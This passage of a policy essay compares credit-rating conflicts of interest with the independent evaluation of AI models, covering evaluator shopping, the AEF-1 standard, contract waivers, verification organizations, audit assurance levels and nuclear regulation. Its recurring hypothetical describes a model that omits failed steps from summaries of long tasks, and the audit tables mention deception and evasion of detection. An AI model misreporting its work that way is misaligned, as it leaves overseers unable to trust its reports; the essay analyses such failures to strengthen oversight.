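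No issuer pays for a bad rating, so an agency that reports a bad result honestly earns nothing. If it calls the investment good instead, it collects the fee but risks its reputation, worth *R* in future profits. Investors discover the lie only if the investment defaults. After a bad test result, the investment really is bad with probability *e*, so the chance of exposure is *e* × *d*. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

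*f* > *e* × *d* × *R*

The table uses invented numbers and a test that is right 90% of the time. Each row below the first changes one of them.

| Case | Fee | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Value of reputation | Expected loss from lying | Agency's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary times | $1 million | 20% | $10 million | $1.8 million | Honest |
| Boom, with fewer defaults | $1 million | 10% | $10 million | $0.9 million | Inflate |
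| More investors trust ratings | $2 million | 20% | $10 million | $1.8 million | Inflate |
| Less future business expected | $1 million | 20% | $5 million | $0.9 million | Inflate |

Booms make the second and third cases more likely. Few investments fail while prices are rising, so a false rating is less likely to be discovered. Investors also check less themselves, which makes a good rating worth more to the issuer and lets the agency charge more for it. The fourth case fits the end of a boom, when the agency expects fewer deals.

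The model also predicts more inflated ratings for large or frequent customers. The SEC found that 12 banks and other arrangers accounted for 80% of the business in a sample of deals based on subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit).

A second agency often makes matters worse in this model, because it gives the issuer another opinion to choose from. But two honest agencies are better than one that inflates its ratings, and requiring issuers to buy ratings from both would remove the problem.

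Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied. In practice, an agency can usually say it made an honest mistake, so reputation probably restrains agencies less than the formula implies.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, but S&P charged investors until July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Using Moody's ratings as a benchmark let the researchers rule out general changes in the bond market as the cause of any shift in S&P's ratings.

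While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. That increase lowered a bond's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974.

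Ratings can rise without becoming less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after each agency began charging issuers, it became better and quicker at predicting defaults, relative to an agency that still charged investors. Perhaps S&P had been too harsh before issuers gave it private information. However, Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, which better information alone doesn't easily explain. Charging issuers may have made ratings both better informed and more generous to valuable customers.

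Going back to investor payment wouldn't remove every conflict either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research that found investor-paid raters leaned toward ratings that suited their clients' holdings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice it.

### More competition, worse ratings

Many policymakers hoped that competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this by examining how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as Fitch's market share grew. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so the researchers could compare industries as well as years.

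As Fitch's share grew, ratings from the two older agencies went up. A typical increase in its share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A- to A, for about one firm in five, or one in nine after adjusting for the firms' finances. The ratings also became less closely tied to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting defaults. Firms rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

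Ratings shopping can't explain this, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly all the bonds anyway. Becker and Milbourn suggest that a good reputation became less valuable once the agencies had to share future business with Fitch, which would lower *R* in the formula above.

It is also possible that Fitch grew fastest where defaults were hard to predict, but Becker and Milbourn found that ordinary accounting figures predicted defaults no less well in those industries. However, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the rise in ratings and found no link with Fitch's share after adjusting for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn also cite research finding that insurance companies' ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market with only one agency. The evidence is a good reason not to count on competition to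 make ratings accurate, but it doesn't establish that competition generally does harm.

### Ratings of mortgage products before 2008

Structured products were very profitable for the agencies, and Moody's profits tripled between 2002 and 2006. Then the housing market fell, and the agencies downgraded huge numbers of these products. More than 11,000 of the downgrades in 2007 and 2008 affected securities that had been rated AAA, according to *The Credit Rating Crisis*.

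The agencies said that hardly anyone had foreseen such a collapse. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2009) tested whether the agencies had also been lenient. They examined 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. A CDO is a structured product built from bonds, loans or slices of other structured products. One of the three big agencies used a computer model to calculate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, but its staff could adjust the result. Griffin and Tang compared the ratings with the model's calculations.

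The AAA portion was larger than the computer model implied in 84% of cases, and the average difference across all the CDOs was 12.1 percentage points. The agency increased the AAA portion most for the weakest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest results, the model implied a AAA portion of 42.6%, but the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the agency made almost no adjustment.

The adjustments seem to have made the ratings less accurate, though expert judgment can improve on a formula. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered more downgrades, and neither the managers' experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. The agency had also applied a looser default standard than the one it published for AAA. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed its own model and published standard, the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB.

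None of this proves that analysts knowingly gave false ratings. One analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it," but the SEC examined more than two million emails and found little direct evidence of misconduct apart from a few embarrassing messages like that one.

In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), Griffin and Tang compared two departments of one agency that had different financial incentives. The ratings department made more favorable assumptions about CDOs than the surveillance department, which monitored them afterward. CDOs that had received the more favorable assumptions were more likely to be downgraded later. The agency evidently employed people who could see the risks more clearly, but other employees issued the initial ratings.

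Researchers disagree about how much shopping contributed. *The Credit Rating Crisis* found that by January 2008, agencies were more likely to have downgraded tranches with only one rating, which is consistent with issuers hiding a worse rating from another agency. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that an agency adjusted its ratings upward when its competitor used more lenient assumptions. This is called catering, because the agencies move toward what the customer wants. A second rating offers little protection if both agencies cater.

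### Three attempts at reform

One reform in the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the financial crisis, called for separating the people who sell ratings from those who decide them, and the SEC adopted rules for this in 2014. Each published rating must also come with a statement that the agency's other business did not influence it.

Separating analysts from salespeople addresses direct sales pressure, but analysts still know that their employer depends on issuers' fees. The effect of the separation is also hard to measure because it applied to every registered agency, so researchers have no comparison group. SEC staff examine each agency every year, but the law bars the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them (SEC, 2025). Examiners can check whether an agency followed its own method, but they cannot demand a better one.

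Another reform, SEC Rule 17g-5, is meant to let rival agencies check a hired agency's rating. Since June 2010, an agency hired to rate a structured product has had to list the deal on a website that other registered agencies can use. The arranger has to give those agencies all the information it gives the hired agency, at the same time. In principle, a rival could then publish its own rating and show that the hired agency's was too lenient.

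Hardly any rival agencies have used Rule 17g-5 to publish unsolicited ratings. The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2019) reports an industry group's view that very few agencies had even asked for access. The group represents issuers, which have to maintain the websites, so it had a reason to call the rule useless. But the SEC was concerned enough to tell its staff to evaluate the rule further. Intralinks' *Will 10 Years of Scrutiny and COVID-19 Market Fallout Affect Rule 17g-5?* says that after ten years the SEC had not identified any unsolicited ratings published under the program. "We have other work to do," a senior manager at one of the big agencies explained.

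Nobody pays the rival rating agency for this work, which probably explains much of the failure. An agency that publishes a harsh rating also risks annoying an issuer that might have hired it for the next deal.

The most ambitious proposal would have taken the choice of rating agency away from issuers. In 2010 the Senate approved an amendment by Senator Al Franken under which a board would assign an agency to give each structured product its first rating. The final law instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and then set up an assignment system "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate" (US Code, 2020), which left the SEC considerable room not to act.

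In its study, published in December 2012, the SEC considered an assignment system, changes to Rule 17g-5 and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended a roundtable as the next step, as the law firm Orrick noted at the time. It held the roundtable in 2013 but never adopted an assignment system. Random assignment was part of the package that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat, but no comparable trial exists for American credit ratings.

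Under an assignment board, agencies would have less reason to work hard if they received work and payment regardless of quality. Bolton and colleagues raise the same concern about paying agencies before they propose a rating, because agencies might then do as little analysis as possible. Advance payment removes the reward for inflating ratings in their model, but it doesn't stop issuers from hiding bad ones. Their proposal therefore combines it with compulsory publication and some oversight of methods.

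### Choosing among AI evaluators

Anyone can pay to test a released AI model, much as Moody's can rate a bond from public accounts, so a developer can't easily suppress every unfavorable opinion of the model. Internal models, early checkpoints and monitoring records are more like structured products, because outsiders can't assess them unless the developer provides access.

Suppose Firm A's model omits a failed step in 4% of long tasks, and Firm A asks three honest evaluators to estimate the rate. If their estimates vary as much as those for the complicated bond, and Firm A publishes only the lowest, the published rate will average 2.7%. AI evaluators use less standardized methods than rating agencies, so their estimates could easily vary more. No public evidence shows that a frontier developer has withheld unfavorable estimates in this way, but doing so would leave little evidence.

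Anyone relying on a published evaluation should ask which other evaluators the developer approached, including any that tested an early version and were not invited back, and whether the evaluator would have been paid if the developer had disliked the result. Private evaluations deserve particular caution. Insurers increasingly rely on private credit ratings, which only the issuer and selected investors see, so others can't compare them with a second opinion. A safety report that a developer shows only to large customers has the same weakness.

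For unpaid evaluators such as METR and Transluce, the value of keeping their access could replace the fee in Bolton and colleagues' formula. An evaluator that approves a dangerous model may also be very unlikely to be exposed. If the model has only a 1% chance of causing a visible accident, an evaluator whose tests are right 90% of the time would turn down a $1 million gain only if its reputation were worth more than $111 million. The formula leaves out concern for safety for its own sake, which many evaluators have, but it suggests that reputation alone is a weak safeguard against rare disasters.

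More evaluators would allow more testing, but they would also give developers more opinions to choose from. The extra competition may not make reports more reliable unless someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator or requires publication of every result.

The comparison between the agency's two departments is especially useful for integrated firms, which may have one team that tests models before release and another that handles cloud customers' complaints afterward. If the second team consistently finds higher failure rates than the first predicted, a board member should ask why, even if both teams seem competent.

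### What a verdict is worth in law

AI evaluators' verdicts don't yet have the legal weight that credit ratings had. Before 2008, an AAA rating let regulated investors buy a product or hold less capital against it, so they had a reason to want the rating even if they doubted it. Dodd-Frank required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, as CLMR's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* describes, but insurers still commonly use ratings to calculate how much capital they need.

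No American law requires an outside evaluator's approval for the general sale of an AI model. Firm A therefore gains less from a favorable report than a bank gained from an AAA rating, and it has less reason to shop for one. An unfavorable report also has less effect than a credit downgrade. A downgrade to junk could force some funds to sell a bond, but Firm A's customers could keep using a model that an evaluator had criticized.

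This would change if lawmakers, insurers or the military required a passing evaluation. Evaluators' work would then matter more, but a developer whose model was close to failing would also have much more to gain from finding a lenient evaluator.

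## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

If lawmakers required models to pass an evaluation, they would also have to stop developers from picking lenient evaluators. At least seven kinds of safeguard could help with this or with the other conflicts in an integrated firm. Some reduce what the firm loses by delaying a release, some make outsiders more likely to learn of a fault, and some give executives a better estimate of the danger. The table lists them from mildest to strongest.

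| Remedy | Conflict it suits | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Readers don't know that an evaluator has a stake in the result | Some loss of privacy | Outsiders keep finding ties that the disclosures left out |
| Firewalls | One part of a firm could exploit what another part learns in confidence | Slower sharing of information | Model staff hear about a fault months after cloud staff do |
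| Evaluators who answer to the board | Managers with release dates control the testers | Directors' time | The board learns of a fault after the release |
| Contract terms that protect honest reports | A contractor loses money by delaying or reporting | The buyer accepts late delivery | Nobody uses the terms, or contractors use them to excuse every delay |
| Assigned and centrally paid examiners | The developer chooses and pays its examiner | A levy, new institutions and slower tests | Strict examiners stop getting assignments |
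| Government testing | Private evaluators need the developer's goodwill | Public money and scarce experts | Bad results appear only for models the government doesn't buy |
| Structural separation | One role gives a firm a lasting reason to misjudge in another | Lost expertise and slower repairs | The separated companies remain tied by contracts |

### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust an evaluation. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and comes with a checklist. The forum is a group of evaluation organizations that Transluce founded and chairs.

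According to the summary in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), evaluators should at least be able to put open-ended queries to the model and ideally see its internals. They also need enough computing power and time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their results. Under AEF-1, the developer must not control the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor of the developer holds in the evaluator. People should stay out of the evaluation if they or their immediate family directly own shares in the developer.

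One question on the checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this misses people who have just left the developer or hope to join it. For example, an evaluator involved in METR's pre-IPO assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, and METR could still truthfully answer no. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

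AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still has the shares, Goodfire would have to disclose them under AEF-1 but could keep assessing OpenAI. It isn't clear from public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The same wording leaves a gap for cloud hosts. If Amazon controlled an evaluator that tested Claude, the rule might not apply, because Amazon hosts Claude but didn't develop it.

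Bak-Coleman is a firm critic of the forum, and some of these gaps are smaller than they look. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts could cover a job offer, and Bak-Coleman's evidence about the METR evaluator comes from disclosures in METR's own report. The forum could close most of the gaps by adding questions about recent jobs, pending offers, and the developer's hosts and investors.

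The ties among the evaluators themselves would be harder to deal with. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes how the forum's 12 members share staff, advisers and donors with each other and with the AI industry. Even if the evaluators disclose these ties, readers won't know from the disclosure how much to discount a result.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make matters worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When they had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

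The AI Evaluator Forum has since asked for more than disclosure. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), its open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with frontier developers. Accenture, which helps businesses adopt Claude, would probably not meet this condition as an evaluator of Anthropic.

### Firewalls and evaluators who answer to the board

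Firm A needs a firewall that stops its cloud staff from passing what they learn about a tenant's model to the people who build Firm A's own models. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing "clean teams" from company mergers, made up of people who can see confidential information but take no part in the decisions it might distort.

A badly designed firewall can also block safety information. If a cloud customer complains that Firm A's model skips steps, the complaint might never reach the model's developers. The rules should therefore let fault reports through but block prices, plans and customers' data. A board could test this by sending a realistic fault report through customer support and measuring how long it takes to reach the model team.

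A firewall does little to help testers whose own managers want the release to go ahead. It would help more if a committee of independent directors appointed the head of testing, set that person's pay and received the test reports unedited. Apollo Research proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims. This would suit such a committee, because directors who aren't engineers can understand whether a particular claim held up.

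Boards also have a conflict of interest, since directors answer for the share price. A tester who reports to the board is better protected from a product manager but still works for a firm that gains from a good result. This arrangement probably does more to get problems fixed than to get them reported. To check whether it works, a director can compare the entries and dates in the testers' own log of serious findings with those in the list that reached the board.

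### Testing a contract change on Firm A

Military buyers and other large customers can change a developer's incentives without a new law. Suppose again that Firm A bears half the harm from an accident, so releasing the unrepaired model costs it an expected $250 million. Repairing the model costs it $280 million, including the $40 million milestone payment it loses by delaying. If the Pentagon agrees to make that payment anyway when Firm A reports a safety problem as the reason for the delay, the repair costs Firm A $240 million, which is $10 million less than releasing the model unrepaired.

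The waiver's effect depends on whom Firm A must tell. If a confidential report to the Pentagon is enough, Firm A makes the repair even with no penalty for concealment. But telling everyone else would still cost it $50 million in lost customers, so it won't do that unless the penalty for concealment exceeds $500 million.

If the Pentagon insists on a public report, reporting and repairing the fault costs $290 million in total. This is Firm A's cheapest choice if the chance of exposure is 25% and the penalty is above $160 million. At lower penalties, Firm A releases the faulty model and says nothing. A waiver for confidential reports is therefore better at getting the fault fixed, though worse at getting it disclosed, than a waiver for public reports.

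Raising the chance of exposure also helps. If outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers doubled it from 25% to 50%, a penalty above $80 million would be enough. The table shows the penalty needed to make a public report the cheapest choice under different assumptions. In the table, the chance that outsiders discover a quiet repair also doubles, from 10% to 20%.

| Case | Penalty needed at a 25% chance of exposure | Penalty needed at a 50% chance |
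| --- | --- | --- |
| No waiver | $500 million | $250 million |
| Waiver for public reports | $160 million | $80 million |
| Waiver, but Firm A bears 40% of the harm | $360 million | $180 million |
| Waiver, but the delay lasts eight weeks | $400 million | $200 million |
| Waiver, but reporting loses $100 million in customers | $600 million | $300 million |
| Waiver, but Firm A puts the chance of an accident at 5% | $660 million | $330 million |

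The waiver for confidential reports is just as sensitive. Firm A's $10 million gain from making the repair equals little more than two days of lost sales, so without a penalty, three more days of delay would change its decision. An optimistic estimate of the accident risk would also change it. If Firm A believed the chance of an accident was 5%, it would expect to bear only $125 million of harm and would not spend $240 million to prevent it. The waiver therefore works much better if someone independent checks the estimate.

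Contractors could abuse a waiver by blaming ordinary delays on safety. The buyer could limit this by capping the length of the delay and having an outside evaluator confirm the fault. The buyer should also promise not to exclude a contractor for honestly reporting a fault, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has given contractors reason to worry about this. The contract should let the contractor warn other customers about any fault that isn't classified.

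### Examiners the developer can't choose

The authors of *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* propose a way to take the choice of examiner away from the developer. An independent verification organization (IVO) is a licensed body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. The proposal would work roughly as follows:

1. The law makes AI companies pay fees into a common fund.
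2. IVOs bid for each job with a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee at the fund chooses among the qualified bidders. The company can object only if it can document a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications.
4. An arbitrator settles disputes about access to information.
5. The fund pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever the result.
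6. A separate oversight body rechecks some of the evaluations, including a random selection, and can suspend or remove a careless IVO.

This takes central payment and rechecks from the successful package in Gujarat and adds something like the assignment board that the US never adopted for credit ratings.

The authors want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding. Suppose Firm A refuses to show an IVO the logs from its long tasks. The IVO then can't say whether the model's summaries are accurate. If the IVO had to choose between pass and fail, Firm A might get a pass by withholding the logs. If the IVO instead publishes a finding of insufficient evidence, with the reason, customers know that a test result is missing and can draw their own conclusions. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial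 auditors sometimes do.

Customers might treat the finding as harmless, and then Firm A would lose nothing by refusing access. IVOs might also overuse it to avoid hard judgments, since they can't be wrong if they never reach a conclusion. A rising share of these findings would be a warning of either problem, so buyers should say in advance how they will respond to such a finding, for example by holding back a payment until the IVO sees the logs.

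The source of the examiners' funding also affects their independence. According to the paper, Meta put $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust holds the members' contracts, so Meta can't simply dismiss them, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's is a more secure source of funding.

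*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes that developers pool the money for assessments, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. That would be quicker than passing a law, but developers could presumably stop paying. Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its member firms carry out outside assessments "where appropriate." The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* would instead make an independent body responsible for accreditation and funding.

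Most of the institutions in the IVO proposal don't exist yet, and they would all draw on the same small group of experts. The leading labs release a new model about every two months, so a process with bidding and arbitration might finish after the model is out of date. It would be more practical to assign each company an examiner for a year or two to test each model as it appears.

### Four levels of assurance

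Even an independent examiner can miss a lot if the examination is shallow. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, and some internal documents | Obvious dangers, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Anything the company conceals |
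| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff | Carelessness and selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples, and long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, and any system, process or decision | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
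| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records of all computing, with surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Entirely new ways to evade detection |

In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be by mid-year. They recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. AAL-3 seemed very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, though they thought heavy investment might make both possible during 2027.

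An AAL-1 audit might miss the fault in Firm A's model. The auditor could run the model on long tasks and check its summaries, but it might not think to do so, and would then rely mostly on what Firm A told it. At AAL-2, the auditor could sample the test logs and ask the testers what worried them. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, compared with $60 million for the repair, so Firm A is more likely to object to the access than to the price.

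The rules on independence also become stricter at higher levels. AAL-2 auditors need cooling-off periods and shouldn't rely too heavily on one client. From AAL-3, someone other than the developer has to pay for the audit. An embedded assessor can therefore have deep access without meeting the conditions for a high level of assurance.

Audits can also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change. Staufer and colleagues ask evaluators to say what would make a result obsolete, such as further training or a new use. An audit of Firm A's model might reasonably expire when Firm A changes the model, its safeguards or the tools the model can use.

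### Government testers

Private evaluators have no legal right to inspect a model, but a government can give its own testers one. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a draft EU rule would let the European Commission's evaluators inspect a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. They would also get every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The AI Act itself mentions access only through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools." The right to inspect infrastructure would be especially useful with an integrated firm, which would hold both the model and the cloud records.

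Access achieves little if the government can't act on what it finds. Anthropic has suggested a bill to Congress. According to the IVO paper, the government would act under it only on an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model. The harm would have to be at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Like California's SB 53, such a law would probably not cover Firm A's finding.

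Placing government testers outside the agencies that buy AI or promote the industry would also help. So would requiring the testers to publish, for every major developer, which models they tested and which requests for access the developer refused.

### What the law requires so far

The IVO paper lists the main American laws and bills as of October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
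| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Requires large frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit of catastrophic risk from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Lets organizations earn official IVO status; doesn't require anyone to use one |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Tries out as many as five IVOs; companies they verify get some help with evidence in civil cases |
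| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | Orders a study of IVOs |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | Would create a voluntary license for IVOs |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Would have licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year and override some state laws |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Would require licensed IVOs to assess very large developers every six months |

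Only Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits of frontier developers. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers, but the law doesn't say who decides whether they are. None of the enacted laws appears to set up a common fund, let a public body assign the auditors, or stop one firm from combining the four roles. The FRONTIER AI Act would have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

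Connecticut's offer of help in court gives companies a reason to seek a lenient verifier, just as rules that relied on AAA ratings once gave banks a reason to seek a lenient rating agency. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

The European Union has been considering who should count as an independent evaluator. Its AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

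### Splitting the roles, as Congress did with nuclear power

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) encouraged companies to build nuclear power plants and also licensed the plants as safe. By the early 1970s, critics were accusing it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems, including doubts raised by researchers at its own laboratories. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspection, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over reactor development.

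The split removed the open conflict of interest, but the regulator's outlook changed more slowly. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission found that the AEC's promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The split also did not improve reporting inside the companies. The commission found that an engineer at the company that built the reactor had warned colleagues after a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

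The NRC could still give too much weight to a company's costs. In late 2001 it let the Davis-Besse nuclear plant run until mid-February instead of ordering it to shut down for an inspection by year's end. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten almost all the way through part of the reactor's steel lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency's wish to save the owner money had strongly influenced the decision.

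We can't tell how much splitting the AEC improved safety, because we can't know how many accidents an undivided AEC would have allowed. Congress split a government agency but left General Electric and Westinghouse intact, even though both designed commercial reactors and worked on reactors for the Navy. The case for splitting up Google or SpaceX therefore has to rest on other evidence. The closest AI parallel to the AEC is CAISI, a government body whose parent, the Commerce Department, has the job of promoting American business.

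A lesser-known part of the 1974 law may be more useful. It requires directors and responsible officers of nuclear companies and their suppliers to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, even before anyone is hurt. They can be personally fined for knowingly failing to report. A similar rule for AI would probably have covered Firm A's finding, which current AI laws leave out, and it would work whether or not the firm was integrated.

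Splitting Firm A itself would lower the share of the harm that the developer must bear to gain from the repair from 56% to 36%, but it could also lower the share the developer does bear. If that share fell from 50% to 40%, the developer would repair the model, which the integrated firm wouldn't do without a waiver. If it fell to 30%, because the developer no longer had any cloud or defense business to lose after an accident, the developer wouldn't make the repair.

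A split could also slow repairs, because the developer would have to negotiate with a separate host over logs, filters and computing time. If this added two weeks, the repair would cost $220 million, and the developer would have to bear more than 44% of the harm for the repair to be financially worthwhile. Independent testers could also lose expertise, because they would no longer have daily contact with the people who built the model. To partly solve this problem for auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees of a developer do narrow technical jobs under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

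The hardest problem is computing power. A separate developer would still have to rent it, perhaps from its former owner, and Anthropic's contracts show how binding that arrangement can be. An evaluator may be just as dependent. Adan and colleagues studied 12 AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computers, money or access behind them were at most partly independent. This result partly follows from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests. Even so, a developer can end an unwelcome evaluation by withdrawing the computing credits it relies on. The NRC had a milder version of this problem because much of its safety research came from national laboratories that belonged to the development side.

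A full breakup is therefore a risky first choice. Lawmakers could get some of the benefit by banning particular combinations of roles, such as a cloud host auditing its own customers or a contractor advising the Pentagon on tests its own model must pass. These bans would cost much less and would let the people who find faults keep working beside the people who can fix them.

### A checklist for judging one firm

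A board member can order the firm to produce most of the documents below, a regulator may be able to demand them, and a procurement officer can make them a condition of the contract. A journalist will usually have to rely on public versions and what employees are willing to share. If a firm won't provide a document, "insufficient evidence" is a reasonable answer to the question the document would help answer.

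| Question | Documents that help answer it |
| --- | --- |
| What would the firm lose by delaying this model? | Securities filings, computing contracts, milestone schedules |
| Who chose and paid the evaluator, and whom else did the firm approach? | The evaluation agreement, the AEF-1 checklist, the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy (METR publishes its own) |
| Has anyone on the evaluation team recently worked for the developer, its host or a competitor, or discussed a job there? | Staff disclosures covering at least the past four years |
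| What did the evaluator ask to see, and what did the firm refuse? | The access log, the scope section of the report |
| Which version did the evaluator test, and when does the result expire? | The evaluation report, the model's release notes |
| Did serious findings reach the board before the release? | The testers' log, dated board papers |
| Can cloud and defense staff pass fault reports to the model team? | Firewall rules, records of past reports |
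| Does the defense contract excuse a delay for safety, and can the firm warn other customers? | The signed contract and every later modification |
| What happened after the last serious finding? | Repair records, all retest results, notices to customers and regulators |
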